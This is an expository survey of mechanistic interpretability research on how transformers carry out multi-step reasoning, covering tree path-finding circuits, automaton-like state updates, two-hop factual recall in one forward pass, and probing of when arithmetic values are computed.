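*Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that finds paths in trees. A tree is a network that branches out from a root node, so that every other node has exactly one parent. The prompt lists the links of a random 16-node tree in which each node has at most two children. It then gives a goal, which is always a node without children, and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per token.

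The model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are far too many possible trees for the model to have memorized them.

Here is a made-up tree of the same size, with each node followed by its children:

```
2  → 8, 3
8  → 5, 12
5  → 11, 1
11 → 14, 9
14 → 6, 4
3  → 0, 7
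12 → 10, 13
1  → 15
```

If the root is 2 and the goal is 6, the path is 2, 8, 5, 11, 14, 6. The first choice, between 8 and 3, is the hardest because both have children and the goal is several levels further down. A search from the root would have to try different branches. The trained model searches from the goal instead, so it never has to choose, because each node has only one parent.

In layer 1, the attention head copies the name of each parent to the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole link. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the model will predict the next node. The heads in layers 2 to 6 can then act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. Each finds the link whose child is the node reached so far and copies the parent to the last position. Each of these layers climbs one level, so a single pass can climb five levels.

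The table follows this circuit through the first two passes for the example.

| Layer | Node added when the path so far is 2 | Node added when the path so far is 2, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (the goal) | 6 (the goal) |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8, where the climb ends |
| 6 | 2, where the climb ends | – |
| Token written | 8 | 5 |

Once the climb reaches the current node, the model writes the node just below it. In the second pass, the model starts from the goal again and climbs through 14, 11 and 5, although it had already found all three in the first pass.

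Brinkmann and colleagues used linear probes to check the first layer. Before it, a probe at the child's position could hardly identify the link (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). After it, the score was 1.00. For the deduction heads they used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching that tests a claim about what a component's output means. If the head in layer 4 only adds the node three levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. The researchers swapped such outputs and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

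$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, calculated for the model with swapped outputs, for random guessing and for the original model. The result is 1 if the swap doesn't change the loss. It was close to 1 for paths of up to five links. For longer paths, the first four layers still behaved as described, but the heads in the last two layers behaved differently.

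### Partial paths at other positions

One of the trees in the paper's appendix shows why longer paths need another method. Its root, 9, has two long branches:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

The goal is node 11, nine levels below the root. Climbing five levels from there reaches node 15, which isn't enough to determine whether the model should write 1 or 7.

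The model handles such cases by climbing from several nodes at once. It uses positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Each register token climbs from a node elsewhere in the tree, while the last position climbs from the goal. The model assigns each register token a starting node before it reads the goal, because the goal comes after the list of links. The starting node depends mostly on the register token's position in the text. For example, the one at position 36 usually starts from node 6.

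The last two layers then join overlapping paths. In this tree, the last position can climb from node 11 to node 6 by layer 4. If one register has meanwhile climbed from 6 to 13 and another from 13 to 9, joining the three paths covers all nine levels in a single pass. The model covers this distance by doing separate parts of the climb in parallel, much like combining permutations in groups.

A probe could read the expected partial paths from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 93%. To test whether the model uses these paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' hidden states with states from another tree. This had no effect on the predictions when the goal was up to four levels away and very little effect at five, but it clearly changed them for more distant goals.

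The model also has a fallback for when it cannot find the whole path. Its last two layers favor children of the current node that have children of their own. This wouldn't help at node 9, where both children have children. But a long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches, so the guess is usually good. The 99.7% accuracy reflects all three methods and does not mean the model can trace every path end to end.

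The training prompts listed the links in random order, but the analysis covers only prompts that start with the links furthest from the root. Brinkmann and colleagues saw similar mechanisms with other orders but did not examine them in detail. They leave open whether large language models would solve the task in the same way.

### An automaton inside a larger model

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the circuit behind written steps in larger transformers, modeled on OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. They trained them from scratch on A5, A4×Z5 and addition modulo 60. A finite-state machine, also called an automaton, can solve each task with 60 states. The models learned to write the running product after every element almost perfectly.

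The circuit is similar to the iteration head. At every step, certain attention heads bring the next element to the position of the last written state. Activation patching showed that the new state is then computed mainly by the feedforward parts, especially those in late layers. The last layer's feedforward part alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct token's score.

A5 has 3,600 combinations of a previous state and a next element, and 60 of them lead to each new state. Zhang and colleagues found neurons, the individual units of a feedforward part, that respond mainly to the combinations leading to one particular state. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the last layer to a state in this way, 80% in the layer before and 39% in the one before that. To compare two prompts, they measured the overlap between the sets of active neurons, $N$ and $N'$:

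$$\frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}.$$

On average, the overlap was close to 1 when both prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. The model therefore treats very different inputs alike if they lead to the same state, as an automaton would.

Zhang and colleagues also put errors into the written states. Errors in states before the last one made almost no difference, but when the last state was wrong, accuracy fell to 1.7%, about chance. This drop is expected if the model computes each state from the last written token, because in a group, applying the next element to a wrong state always gives a wrong result.

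Training the model on examples with this kind of error raised its accuracy to 89.6%. Probes could then read the true previous state from the hidden states even though the text contained a false one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to retrieve the true state from its computation at the previous step. The training data can therefore determine whether the written state is the model's only usable record of its progress.

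Models that had seen chains with missing steps could work ahead. Probes on these models found the next state and the two after it, with the more distant states appearing in deeper layers. Here, several updates fit into one pass, each at a greater depth. (Kudo and colleagues used probes to look for early results of this kind in pretrained models doing arithmetic.)

Even when it wrote out the states, the transformer became less accurate on lists longer than those it was trained on. A version trained on lists of up to 20 elements was right 98% of the time at 21 elements, 53% at 23 and never at 30. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a hidden state from each step to the next, was right every time at all these lengths. A transformer can therefore fail on inputs longer than those it has seen even when each token requires only a constant amount of work.

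### Reading earlier steps in pretrained models

Circuits are harder to trace in pretrained models. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (2023) on logic problems about made-up creatures. One problem states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. The model writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is therefore a tumpus, before concluding that he is bright. The invented words keep the model from relying on facts it learned in training.

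Dutta and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head to find the heads that write the next word of the chain. All of these heads were in the 16th of the model's 32 layers or later. The researchers then traced where those heads got the word. When the model was about to write that Max is a tumpus, some heads took "tumpus" from the sentence the model had just written, others from the question, and others from the worked examples in the prompt, where the same word can play a different role.

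Llama 2 thus has attention heads that read earlier written results, but it doesn't depend on those results the way the small models do. Every word of the chain in these logic problems is already in the question, so the written steps repeat words the model already has, whereas the intermediate states in the polynomial task appear nowhere in the input.

When researchers switch off one head in a large model, others often take over, which can make an important head look unimportant. Dutta and colleagues therefore traced all the routes together without switching any off. Their maps show where the heads read, but not how much the answer depends on each source. In a separate test, they found that about 400 of the model's 1,024 heads, still far too many to describe one by one, were enough to keep more than 90% of its original accuracy.

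*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) continues the search in pretrained models, using interventions to look for the attention heads responsible for each component of a written deduction. It leaves out the feedforward layers, on the grounds that attention is mainly responsible for moving and relating information. If pretrained models update states as Zhang and colleagues' models do, such a search could find the heads that fetch the inputs but would miss the neurons that compute the result.

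*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) includes attention maps for Qwen3-8B on a logic problem. In one pattern it describes, a head links a copied stretch of text to the original. This resembles how Llama 2 reads earlier text, but an attention map cannot show whether the head affects the answer.

### Storing a state or starting a new search

The written states in the polynomial task and the written path in the tree model both look like a chain of thought. In the polynomial task, each written state replaces all the inputs before it. Once the model has written 39, it no longer needs the 7, the 3 or the 4, so each pass only has to do one update.

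In the tree model, each written node sets where the next pass's climb ends, but the climb starts again from the goal. In the made-up tree, the five passes climb 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 levels, or 15 in total, although the first pass had already found the whole path. Writing also can't help with the hardest decision, the choice of the first branch, because the model hasn't written anything yet. It has to find the right branch within the six layers of one pass, just as it would for a direct answer.

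Writing the path in the opposite order would remove this difficulty. The model could start at the goal, look up one parent per token until it reached the root, and then copy the list in reverse. Each forward pass could continue the search from the last node written. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies this method in one-layer transformers.

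## Two-step factual questions answered in one forward pass

The tree model's prompt contained every link it needed. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model has to recall from its weights that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop. Lennon is the bridge entity, because he is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. To answer directly, the model has to do both lookups in one forward pass, the second in a later layer than the first.

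### From Imagine to Yoko Ono

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six models process two-step questions layer by layer: LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, LLaMA 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Pythia, a family of open research models, with 6.9 and 12 billion. They generated 82,020 of these questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

A model can complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" correctly without doing two lookups. It could link the song directly to Yoko Ono, or name a famous spouse regardless of the song. Biran and colleagues therefore gave each model two shortened prompts for each question, in this case "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if either produced the right answer. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

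From the rest they drew two samples per model. The first had questions that the model answered correctly and whose first hop it also answered correctly when asked separately. The second had questions that the model got wrong although it could answer both hops separately. Each sample contained between 172 and 656 questions.

These filters may still let some shortcuts through. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule that excluded every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data. That rule would probably exclude the Imagine question, since many texts about the song mention Yoko Ono.

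Biran and colleagues looked for the two hops by applying Patchscopes at the last token of "Imagine" and at the final "is". The model has already read "the performer of" when it reaches "Imagine", so the hidden state there can change from representing the song to representing its performer. The researchers inserted the state from each layer into every layer of a second prompt, generated three texts each time, and counted a success if any of them named the entity.

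In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became decodable at the "Imagine" position at layer 8.9 on average, counting only questions the model answered correctly. The answer became decodable at the final position at layer 13.5. To see when information moved between the two positions, the researchers blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is" in windows of seven layers and checked whether the output changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the final position. The first sign of a transfer came at layer 10.2 on average.

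The other models showed the same order. The table gives the mean layers, along with the results of an intervention called back-patching.

| Model | Layers | Bridge decodable, correct answers | Bridge decodable, failures | Answer decodable, correct answers | Failures that some back-patch repaired ("Imagine" / "is") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
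| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% / 62% |

The averages exclude many questions. When the model answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of cases and the answer in 71% to 86%. Biran and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds.

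### Failures and back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they resolve the bridge entity too late. LLaMA 3 8B fits this explanation well. In its failures, the bridge entity appeared three layers later than in its successes, at layer 11.9, while the first sign of a transfer to the final position came earlier, at layer 7.5. The model seems to have passed information on before it had identified Lennon. (For failures, any change in the wrong output counted as a sign of transfer, so the two transfer figures are not fully comparable.)

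The evidence from the other models is mixed. The delay was about two layers out of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B and 1.3 layers in Pythia 12B, but negligible in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes, so something else must have gone wrong in many of those cases.

The models had not simply run out of layers either. When LLaMA 3 8B succeeded, the answer was decodable before the middle of the stack, so a delay of three layers would leave plenty of room for a second lookup if every layer could perform one. Biran and colleagues suggest that the later layers may lack the facts needed. The model can find Lennon's spouse when the question names him, because his name enters at the first layer. If his name emerges only in layer 12, the layers that could look up his spouse may already have run.

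Back-patching tests this idea by copying a hidden state from a late layer into an earlier one. The researchers run the model once and save, for example, the state at "is" after layer 20. They then run the same prompt again, insert the saved state at the same position in layer 8, and let the pass continue. Layers 9 to 20 can then process a result that was not available to them in the first run.

Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. The highest rate was for Pythia 6.9B, patched at the "Imagine" position. In the LLaMA models, patching the final position worked better than patching the "Imagine" position, which suggests that the second hop was more often the cause of failure.

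These rates count a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later source and an earlier target, and one with 80 layers has 3,160, so some repairs could be due to chance. The reported 100% success on questions that the model already answered correctly uses the same rule, so it doesn't show that back-patching is harmless. Using the method in practice would require knowing the right pair in advance. Biran and colleagues say that it isn't a practical way to get answers and that a written chain of thought would work far better.

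Still, the repairs show that many failed passes contained enough information to reach the answer if some of the layers were run again. Writing a token also allows a second run, without anyone having to choose the layers.

Patchscopes could decode the correct answer from the final position in 33% to 65% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly. The model may have retrieved Yoko Ono, but a different answer then outranked her. The hidden state may also have contained only Lennon and the request for a spouse, with the second lookup happening in the layers after the insertion.

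### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model does the hops one after another, the bridge entity should become decodable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* using MQuAKE, a dataset with questions of up to four hops. A four-hop question could be "What is the official language of the country where the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* was born?" The chain is Lennon, Ono, Japan, Japanese.

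Liu and colleagues used the Patchscopes setup of Biran and colleagues on Llama 3 8B and on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They looked at questions where the model got both the final answer and each fact in the chain right. The table shows the results for Llama 3. They measured the bridge entity at the subject's last token (the end of "Imagine" in the example) and the answer at the question's last token.

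| Hops | Mean first layer, first bridge entity | Mean first layer, final answer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the final answer was decodable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. At the last token, the four entities were decodable in reverse order, with the answer (Japanese in the example) at layer 4.2, Japan at 6.1, Ono at 13.2 and Lennon at 19.4.

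Two-hop questions showed no inversion on average, which agrees with the earlier work, but results varied widely between questions. The last column compares the two entities within each question, and the answer came first in 37% of the 258 two-hop questions where both were decodable.

In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the final answer on average. On four-hop questions, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. Only one model therefore supports the claim that the final answer appears before the first bridge entity on average.

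### Recall first, select later

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by a process they call probabilistic recall and extraction. In their account, the feedforward parts of the early layers recall many related facts at once, each with some probability. Attention in deeper layers then picks out the information that fits the question. Recall happens across layers, as a hidden state shifts from representing the song to representing its performer, and across tokens, as the wording of the question so far makes some answers more likely. At the last token of the example question, the context includes "official language" and "born", which could be enough to bring up Japanese before the model has identified Lennon.

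They write the probability of the answer as a sum over different paths:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $e_n$ the answer and $\pi$ a path. One path goes through all the hops in order, while another recalls the answer directly. On two-hop questions the ordered path usually dominates, so the averages look like a sequence of lookups. With more hops it becomes less reliable, and direct recall matters more.

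Liu and colleagues used activation patching to test whether early recall affects the answer. They took one activation at a time from a run with noise added to the subject's starting vector, patched it into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, patching the early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than patching at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, patching at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than patching at the subject.

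Llama 3 had the clear inversion, but its early states at the end of the question mattered comparatively little. These states mattered more in GPT-J, where the first bridge entity still came first on average. This weakens the case that the inversion shows how models find their answers, because an early decodable answer in Llama 3 could be a by-product that the model hardly uses.

Patchscopes results can also be noisy. Liu and colleagues note that the method can produce nearly random text when the inserted state comes from an early layer, and this text often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. A single chance mention of the correct answer can then set the earliest layer for that question. Four-hop chains that end in a country or a language would be especially vulnerable.

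They tried to remove such text by comparing it with the original question and keeping only the most similar 10%. When they applied this cutoff across the whole dataset, the averages for Llama 3's four-hop questions were 5.9 for the first bridge entity and 5.8 for the answer. Applying it separately to each question gave 5.9 and 5.1. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with the dataset-wide cutoff and 0.8 with the per-question cutoff.

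Even without noise, the layer numbers depend on the questions. For two-hop questions in the same Llama 3 8B model, Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity at layer 8.9 and Liu and colleagues at layer 4.6.

Both accounts can explain back-patching: the inserted state may give the second lookup access to early layers that store the fact, or it may strengthen early recall of the answer. A model that directly recalls the answer to a four-hop question has not done four lookups in a row, so a correct answer is weak evidence of four serial steps unless the test rules out direct recall.

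### Facts that a model learned separately

One way to rule out that a model saw the answer in pretraining is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

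They made 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so the models could learn the kind of reasoning the task required. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

All four models learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they answered directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and both gave the correct answer no higher probability than an answer taken at random from another test question.

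This result would be surprising if the only problem were that some facts sat in the wrong layers. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were scattered evenly over the layers, the two facts needed for a question would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. They also forced the order in Llama 3 by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, keeping all other layers fixed, before training the whole model on two-hop questions. Accuracy on new chains stayed near chance.

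In another attempt, training rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the chains it was trained on, but not for new ones.

Llama 3 had some success answering directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained them among ten unrelated chains. In the first case, Russ's name appears in the same text as Showing, so the model could learn a direct link from one to the other. In the second, the model can use attention to retrieve both facts from the prompt instead of recalling them from its weights.

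The most informative success combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and then asked questions such as who created Nadia's favorite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, when asked about each fact separately, the model correctly answered more than 99% of the questions about invented facts and about 65% of those about real ones. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-step questions without writing out the intermediate step. Nadia never appeared in a text with Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts within its layers.

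Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to play two roles that ordinary training teaches separately. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, and to start from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The hidden state that makes the model write a name may be unsuitable for looking up a fact about that name. Writing the name solves this because the model then receives it as ordinary input. But Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation doesn't account for why models can combine an invented first fact with a real second one.

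### When upper layers only learn to output a fact

Experiments on small models trained from scratch offer a possible answer. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 artificial entities. The training data included 95% of the facts both alone and as parts of two-hop questions, and the other 5% only alone.

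The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from the 95%, even if it had seen the first fact only on its own. When it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn from a single fact. By layer 5, the model has already found the fact's answer, and the remaining layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, layer 5 holds the bridge entity, so the upper layers must do another lookup. They were never trained to do this for facts that appeared only alone.

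In a test of this, a linear formula predicted the last layer's state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions, where more of the computation happens in the upper layers.

They then repaired the failures in two ways without adding layers. First, they trained the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens. This greatly improved accuracy without any extra two-hop examples. Second, they made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so information passes through the same four layers twice. A fact learned in the first round is then available in the second.

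With shared weights, the model answered 97% of questions correctly when it had seen the second fact only on its own, and 84% when it had seen both facts only on their own. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%. Sharing the weights also made the model's representations of the bridge entity in its two roles more alike. The similarity between the entity's state at layer 5 and the state of its name at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

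Both the original and the repaired model send information through eight layers, so the original doesn't fail because it has too few. This could also explain the pattern Balesni and colleagues found. A well-known fact about Scala has probably appeared in many pretraining contexts, including some that required the upper layers to look it up, while a newly learned fact about Hay has not. The results from the small models make this plausible, but they don't show that Llama 3 fails for the same reason.

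### Newer models

Models from 2025 do much better on real facts. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from around January 2026, tested them on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

Many of the questions connect unrelated facts through a number, so a training text is unlikely to contain the whole chain. Greenblatt built the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided steps that a model could treat as a single familiar phrase, such as "17th US president". Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge can explain few of its failures without written reasoning.

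The table shows accuracy without written steps. In the columns marked "with counting", the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These filler tokens carry no information about the problem.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with counting | Three hops | Three hops, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

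GPT-4, from 2023, managed 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. All the models were at or near chance on four hops.

The Gemini results are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, and limited replies to 20 tokens. He estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

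Accuracy also depends on which facts the questions use. With a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Dependent lookups are harder for these models than parallel ones. With counting, Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, 89% of the time. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, accuracy fell to 36%. The model can recall the two numbers at the same time, but it has to add them before it can look up the element.

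Opus 4.5 did far better when it didn't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt put tables of all possible facts for each hop into the prompt, then repeated both the tables and the question. The model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Repeating text adds no depth, so the model's layers were enough for a longer chain than it could manage from memory, at least when each step was simple matching. Recalling a fact may take more layers than finding it in a table, or the fact may be available only in layers that the computation has already passed.

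Open-weight models can also answer some two-hop questions directly. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked for the last letter of a name that the models first had to recall, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana (Chandigarh, so "h"). Without filler tokens, DeepSeek V3 answered 61% of 637 questions correctly and Kimi K2 answered 69%. These scores are not comparable with Greenblatt's, because the questions have only 26 possible answers and the second step is about spelling.

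In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* reported quick tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model and described it as a big step up on multi-hop questions. The model was told not to use reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's response data showed that it used none. Many of the questions were new, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers, but informal tests are weaker evidence than a fixed dataset.

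The author's tentative explanation is that Astra loops, running information through some of its layers more than once. This would let it retrieve facts stored in early layers several times, much as shared weights did for Zhang and colleagues' small model. If Astra does loop, its scores would not measure what an ordinary stack of layers can do in one pass.

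## Which values in an arithmetic problem are computed before writing and which during it

To answer a two-step factual question directly, a model has to recall two facts and use them in the right order. Arithmetic problems don't require this recall because the prompt contains every number. This makes it easier to find out whether a model computes each value while reading the problem or only while writing the solution.

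### Probing for each value at every token

Kudo and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems at five levels. All numbers and results are single digits, and the letters, digits and signs change from problem to problem.

| Level | Example | Question | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2 | A=? | 1 |
| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A | B=? | 2 |
| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3 | A=? | 2 |
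| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5 | A=? | 2 (C is a distractor) |
| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | A=? | 3 |

Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write its solution. At level 3, the solution looks like this:

```
A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6
```

Most of the models solved nearly every problem this way. The exception was the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy fell to 38% at level 5.

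Using their separate probes for each token and layer, the researchers counted a value $v$ as computed at the first token where a probe on any layer was right more than 90% of the time:

$$t^*(v)=\min\{\,t \mid \max_{\ell}\,\mathrm{acc}(t,\ell,v)>0.9\,\}.$$

The count $t$ is 0 at the first written token, so a negative $t^*$ means the model computed the value while reading the problem. The table shows the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before and during writing.

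| Level | Value | Operations needed | Before writing | During writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| 2 | A | 1 | 49.2% | 100% |
| 2 | B | 2 | 21.2% | 100% |
| 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| 3 | A | 2 | 17.9% | 100% |
| 4 | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
| 4 | C (distractor) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| 4 | A | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| 5 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| 5 | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| 5 | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

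By the 90% rule, the model computed none of these values in advance. The same was true of all nine models at level 3. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models work out the answer as they write.

The scores of 100% are expected. To write 5 after "B=", the model needs a hidden state that picks 5 out of the whole vocabulary, so a probe on that state will find it. The timing is more informative. At level 3, a probe could first read B in the equation B=5, and A only in the last equation, A=6. After writing B=5, the model needed just one more addition to get the answer, but it didn't do that addition until it had to write the result.

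### What a score of 50% can mean

A random guess among ten digits is right 10% of the time, but some digits may be more common than others in the test problems. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% for A at level 3, which is probably the share of the most common answer. If so, the 17.9% for Qwen2.5-7B means the probe found almost nothing about A.

The 50.5% for B is well above that level, and the 90% rule hides this. The model may have computed B in about half of the problems, or narrowed it down to a few possible digits in most of them. A probe could also get part of this score without the model doing any addition, by reading both numbers from the hidden state and guessing that two large numbers have a large sum.

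Other models varied widely on the same value, from 28.9% for Mistral-Nemo 12B to 67.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. At level 4, before the model starts writing, the probes decode the distractor C almost as accurately as B, although the examples in the prompt show that the solution never uses C. Any early work Qwen2.5-7B does on one-step values is therefore not limited to the ones it will need.

Kudo and colleagues originally reached a different conclusion, that models solve one-step parts in advance and leave longer calculations for the written solution. In the first version of their paper, posted in 2024 as *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, their probes read B at level 3 with 99.7% accuracy before Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything, and A with 54.7%.

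The change is probably due to the later rule that no arithmetic expression may appear in both the training and test problems. Only 110 sums and differences have single-digit numbers and a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems can include each of them many times. A probe that detects 2, + and 3 in a hidden state can then learn that this combination goes with 5, even if the model has not added the numbers.

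### How the examples in the prompt change the timing

The solved examples indicate that the model can write out every step, so computing anything early has little benefit. Kudo and colleagues tested two other formats on Qwen2.5-7B with the same level 3 problems.

| Solution shown in the examples | B before writing | A before writing | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain, as above | 50.5% | 17.9% | 100% |
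| B=5, A=6 | 69.7% | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| A=6 | 69.1% | 40.8% | 77.8% |

When the examples showed only the answer, the probes' accuracy for A before writing more than doubled. The model can therefore do more computation before writing than it does when it expects to write out the full chain. Even in the answer-only format, probe accuracy stayed below 90% for every value at every token, so the strict rule would again have missed the difference.

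Qwen2.5-7B also gave the right answer to 77.8% of these problems without writing B. Two small operations usually fit into one forward pass, then, or the model takes a shortcut and adds 1, 2 and 3 in whatever order suits it. At level 3, writing makes the model more reliable, but a lack of layers can't be the main reason why it computes so late. (Yu's probes of direct answers, covered in the next section, used longer problems.)

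### Which part of the text the answer depends on

To check whether Qwen2.5-7B relies on its written steps, Kudo and colleagues used activation patching between level 3 problems with different numbers. They patched one equation and four layers at a time, then checked whether the next number changed to the one from the other problem.

Patches in the written solution often changed the final answer, while patches in the problem text had little effect. The results for the intermediate numbers were more specific:

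- The 5 in "B=5" changed when the researchers patched the written copy of B=2+3. Patching the same equation in the problem had almost no effect.
- The 5 in "A=1+5" changed when they patched the written B=5, but not when they patched B=2+3. The model therefore reads the stored result and doesn't add 2 and 3 again.

This is similar to how the small transformers compute each state from the last one they wrote. It also suggests that the partial information the model has about B before writing barely contributes to the solution. The other model families, though, showed a weak link between the problem text and the written B=5.

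However, the researchers kept the solution text fixed up to the number in question, so patching the problem text could not change the steps in between. The experiment therefore would not detect early computation that influences the answer by shaping which steps the model writes. The patches show only that the model takes its numbers from the steps when those steps are already in place.

### Where in the layers a sum appears

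*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) looks more closely at a single written step. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers, word problems that need only addition, and had it write each step in the form `<a+b=c>`. Their probes read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes the first digit of the result.

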